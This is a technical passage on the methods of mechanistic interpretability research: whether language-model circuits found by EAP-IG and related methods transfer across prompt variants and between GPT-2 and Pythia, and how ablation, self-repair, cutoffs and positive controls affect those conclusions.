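One of the paper's main figures needs careful reading. The paper reports that adding a band's own connections to the core that all five conditions share helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it helped that band. It defines a band's own connections as those found in no other condition, and it also reports that such connections contribute almost nothing. Yet adding them closed the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. The test probably added everything outside the core, including connections that several bands share. That would make the high transfer less surprising, but it wouldn't affect the other results.

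The study also lacks a positive control, a real difference that its tests could detect. The researchers tried a reversed copying task, but the models got none of it right. They also tried removing the ten extra words, but the models used the same mechanism as before. The researchers consider the lack of a positive control the study's most important limitation.

#### Variants whose circuits don't transfer

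Some prompt changes do seem to need different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* (May 2026) built 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, sentence structure or kind of words. It used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. For each variant, the researchers ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts from that variant and from related ones.

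They counted a transfer as failed only if the borrowed circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than a noise floor. To set the floor, they resampled the test prompts 2,000 times in pairs and took the 95th percentile of the difference in faithfulness within a pair.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Linking objects to boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
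| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The mean Jaccard overlap between variants' circuits ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, model and type of change. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, while random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.026. Overlap also predicted transfer poorly. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

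The clearest IOI failure came from replacing names with letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person". Neither the name circuit nor the letter circuit transferred to the other's prompts in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On name prompts, the letter circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. But the letter prompts also end in "Person", which has already appeared three times, so induction heads could promote a letter without the rest of the IOI circuit.

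Some of the other failures were narrow. One Llama circuit fell short by 6.4 percentage points, when the noise floor was 4.7 points. That floor includes variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit. A stricter baseline would use a second circuit found on new prompts from the same variant.

Failure in one direction is weaker evidence, because one circuit may contain the other. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. They attribute the difference to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits kept 3.2% of the model's connections and the common-word circuits 2.5%. Size can't explain the one-way failures in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, where every circuit had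 5% of the connections. Researchers testing a circuit in another model should therefore compare circuits of equal size as well as circuits that reach the same faithfulness.

Pooling different prompts can also hide differences in the mechanisms a model uses for them. When the researchers ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small with an equal mixture of IOI and sequence prompts, it returned one circuit that scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit found on sequences alone scored −0.47 on IOI. So a high average score across templates doesn't mean that the target model uses one mechanism for all of them.

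#### Using this variation as a baseline

These results suggest a control, which involves finding the circuit separately for each template in both models, labeling the heads by role, and calculating the overlap between the two models on the same template and between different templates in the same model. Suppose GPT-2 and Pythia overlap at 0.50 on the same template. If two GPT-2 templates also overlap at about 0.50, changing the model has made no more difference than changing the template. If templates overlap at 0.80 within each model, the gap between the models needs an explanation other than variation between templates.

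### Changing the method, the metric and the cutoff

EAP-IG and RelP can disagree about a circuit even within one model, so a failure that appears with only one of them may come from the method. A failure may also occur because the circuit tested was too small. In Pythia models of 160 million parameters or more, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed three to five times as many connections to do comparably well. A small EAP-IG circuit that fails in Pythia is therefore poor evidence that Pythia lacks a compact circuit.

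The two methods also chose quite different connections, with overlaps of 0.28 to 0.60, but both led to the conclusion that circuits from different frequency bands are interchangeable. A conclusion about a circuit ported to another model family should likewise hold under both methods, even if they select different connections.

Cutoffs are worth checking in the same way. Li and Subramani found an overlap of about 0.38 between RelP circuits for different tasks when they kept every part selected on at least half of the prompts. When a part had to be selected on every prompt, the circuits shrank and the overlap fell almost to zero.

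The researcher should also check which connections each test keeps as part of the circuit. Looser tests keep every outgoing connection from each selected head or MLP block, while stricter ones keep only the selected connections. In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all five conditions had an accuracy 0.85 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the looser test. Using the looser test on the source model and the stricter one on the target could by itself make the replication fail.

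### When removing a head changes nothing

A head can matter even if removing it has no visible effect, because later heads can make up for the loss. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two ways this happens in GPT-2 small when the name movers in layer 9 stop working. Backup heads attend more to the names and copy them. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend less to the names and so suppress them less, which accounts for 39% of the recovery.

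If a head has a large direct effect on the logits but removing it has a small total effect, the head was active and other parts of the model compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* compares these effects for each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect is largest. Most heads do little on most text, so averaging over all tokens would mix the compensation with noise.

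Group ablation tests the same explanation in another way. In the target model, the researcher can:

1. Ablate the candidate name movers together.
2. Measure how the direct effect of every later head changes.
3. Ablate the candidates again, along with the heads whose contribution to the right answer rose.
4. Compare the result with the same procedure applied to matched random heads.

A large drop at step 3 that the random heads don't produce would show that the candidates and their backups share the function. Step 2 has to use the target model's own responses, because its backup heads may not resemble those in GPT-2 small. Negative heads need separate treatment because they suppress the correct name, so removing them as well can raise the logit difference and hide the drop caused by removing the other heads.

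Measuring direct effects on the logits can't explain every null result. S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so the researcher should test them as a group with path patching instead.

### What would show a real difference

A failed prediction is evidence of a different mechanism when the failure persists across wordings, name orders, samples and methods, in a model that does the task well. The failure should also appear in more than one training seed, if the developer has released several. The tests must be sensitive enough to detect a difference, and known differences within one model can serve as a positive control. In GPT-2 small, for example, the IOI circuit scored 0.63 on its own task but 0.24 on sequence completion. If the chosen tests couldn't distinguish the IOI circuit from the sequence-completion circuit, they wouldn't support a claim about two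 families.

A researcher who tests several target models should report the results for each one separately. When Bayat Makou and colleagues pooled five Pythia models, they found a correlation of 0.96 between a circuit's size and the share of its connections common to all conditions, but the average correlation within individual models was 0.01. Pooling GPT-2 and Pythia models could create a similar pattern that looks like a difference between families.

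The researcher also needs an alternative circuit, because showing that the GPT-2 account fails in Pythia doesn't explain what Pythia does instead. The alternative should pass the same tests in Pythia, with the same number of heads or connections, and fail at least one of them in GPT-2 small.

The strongest candidate so far is the 82-point drop in Pythia 1B's IOI accuracy when Xu removed its previous token heads. Removing its induction heads lowered accuracy by only 1 point. One rival hypothesis is that previous token heads help Pythia detect the repeated name without going through induction heads. For the drop to support this hypothesis, it would have to appear in the logit difference, exceed the drops from removing matched random sets of heads, and hold across several prompt wordings. Path patching would also have to show a route from the previous token heads to the S-inhibition heads that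 bypasses the induction heads. A circuit built on that route should then be faithful in Pythia 1B and much less faithful in GPT-2 small.
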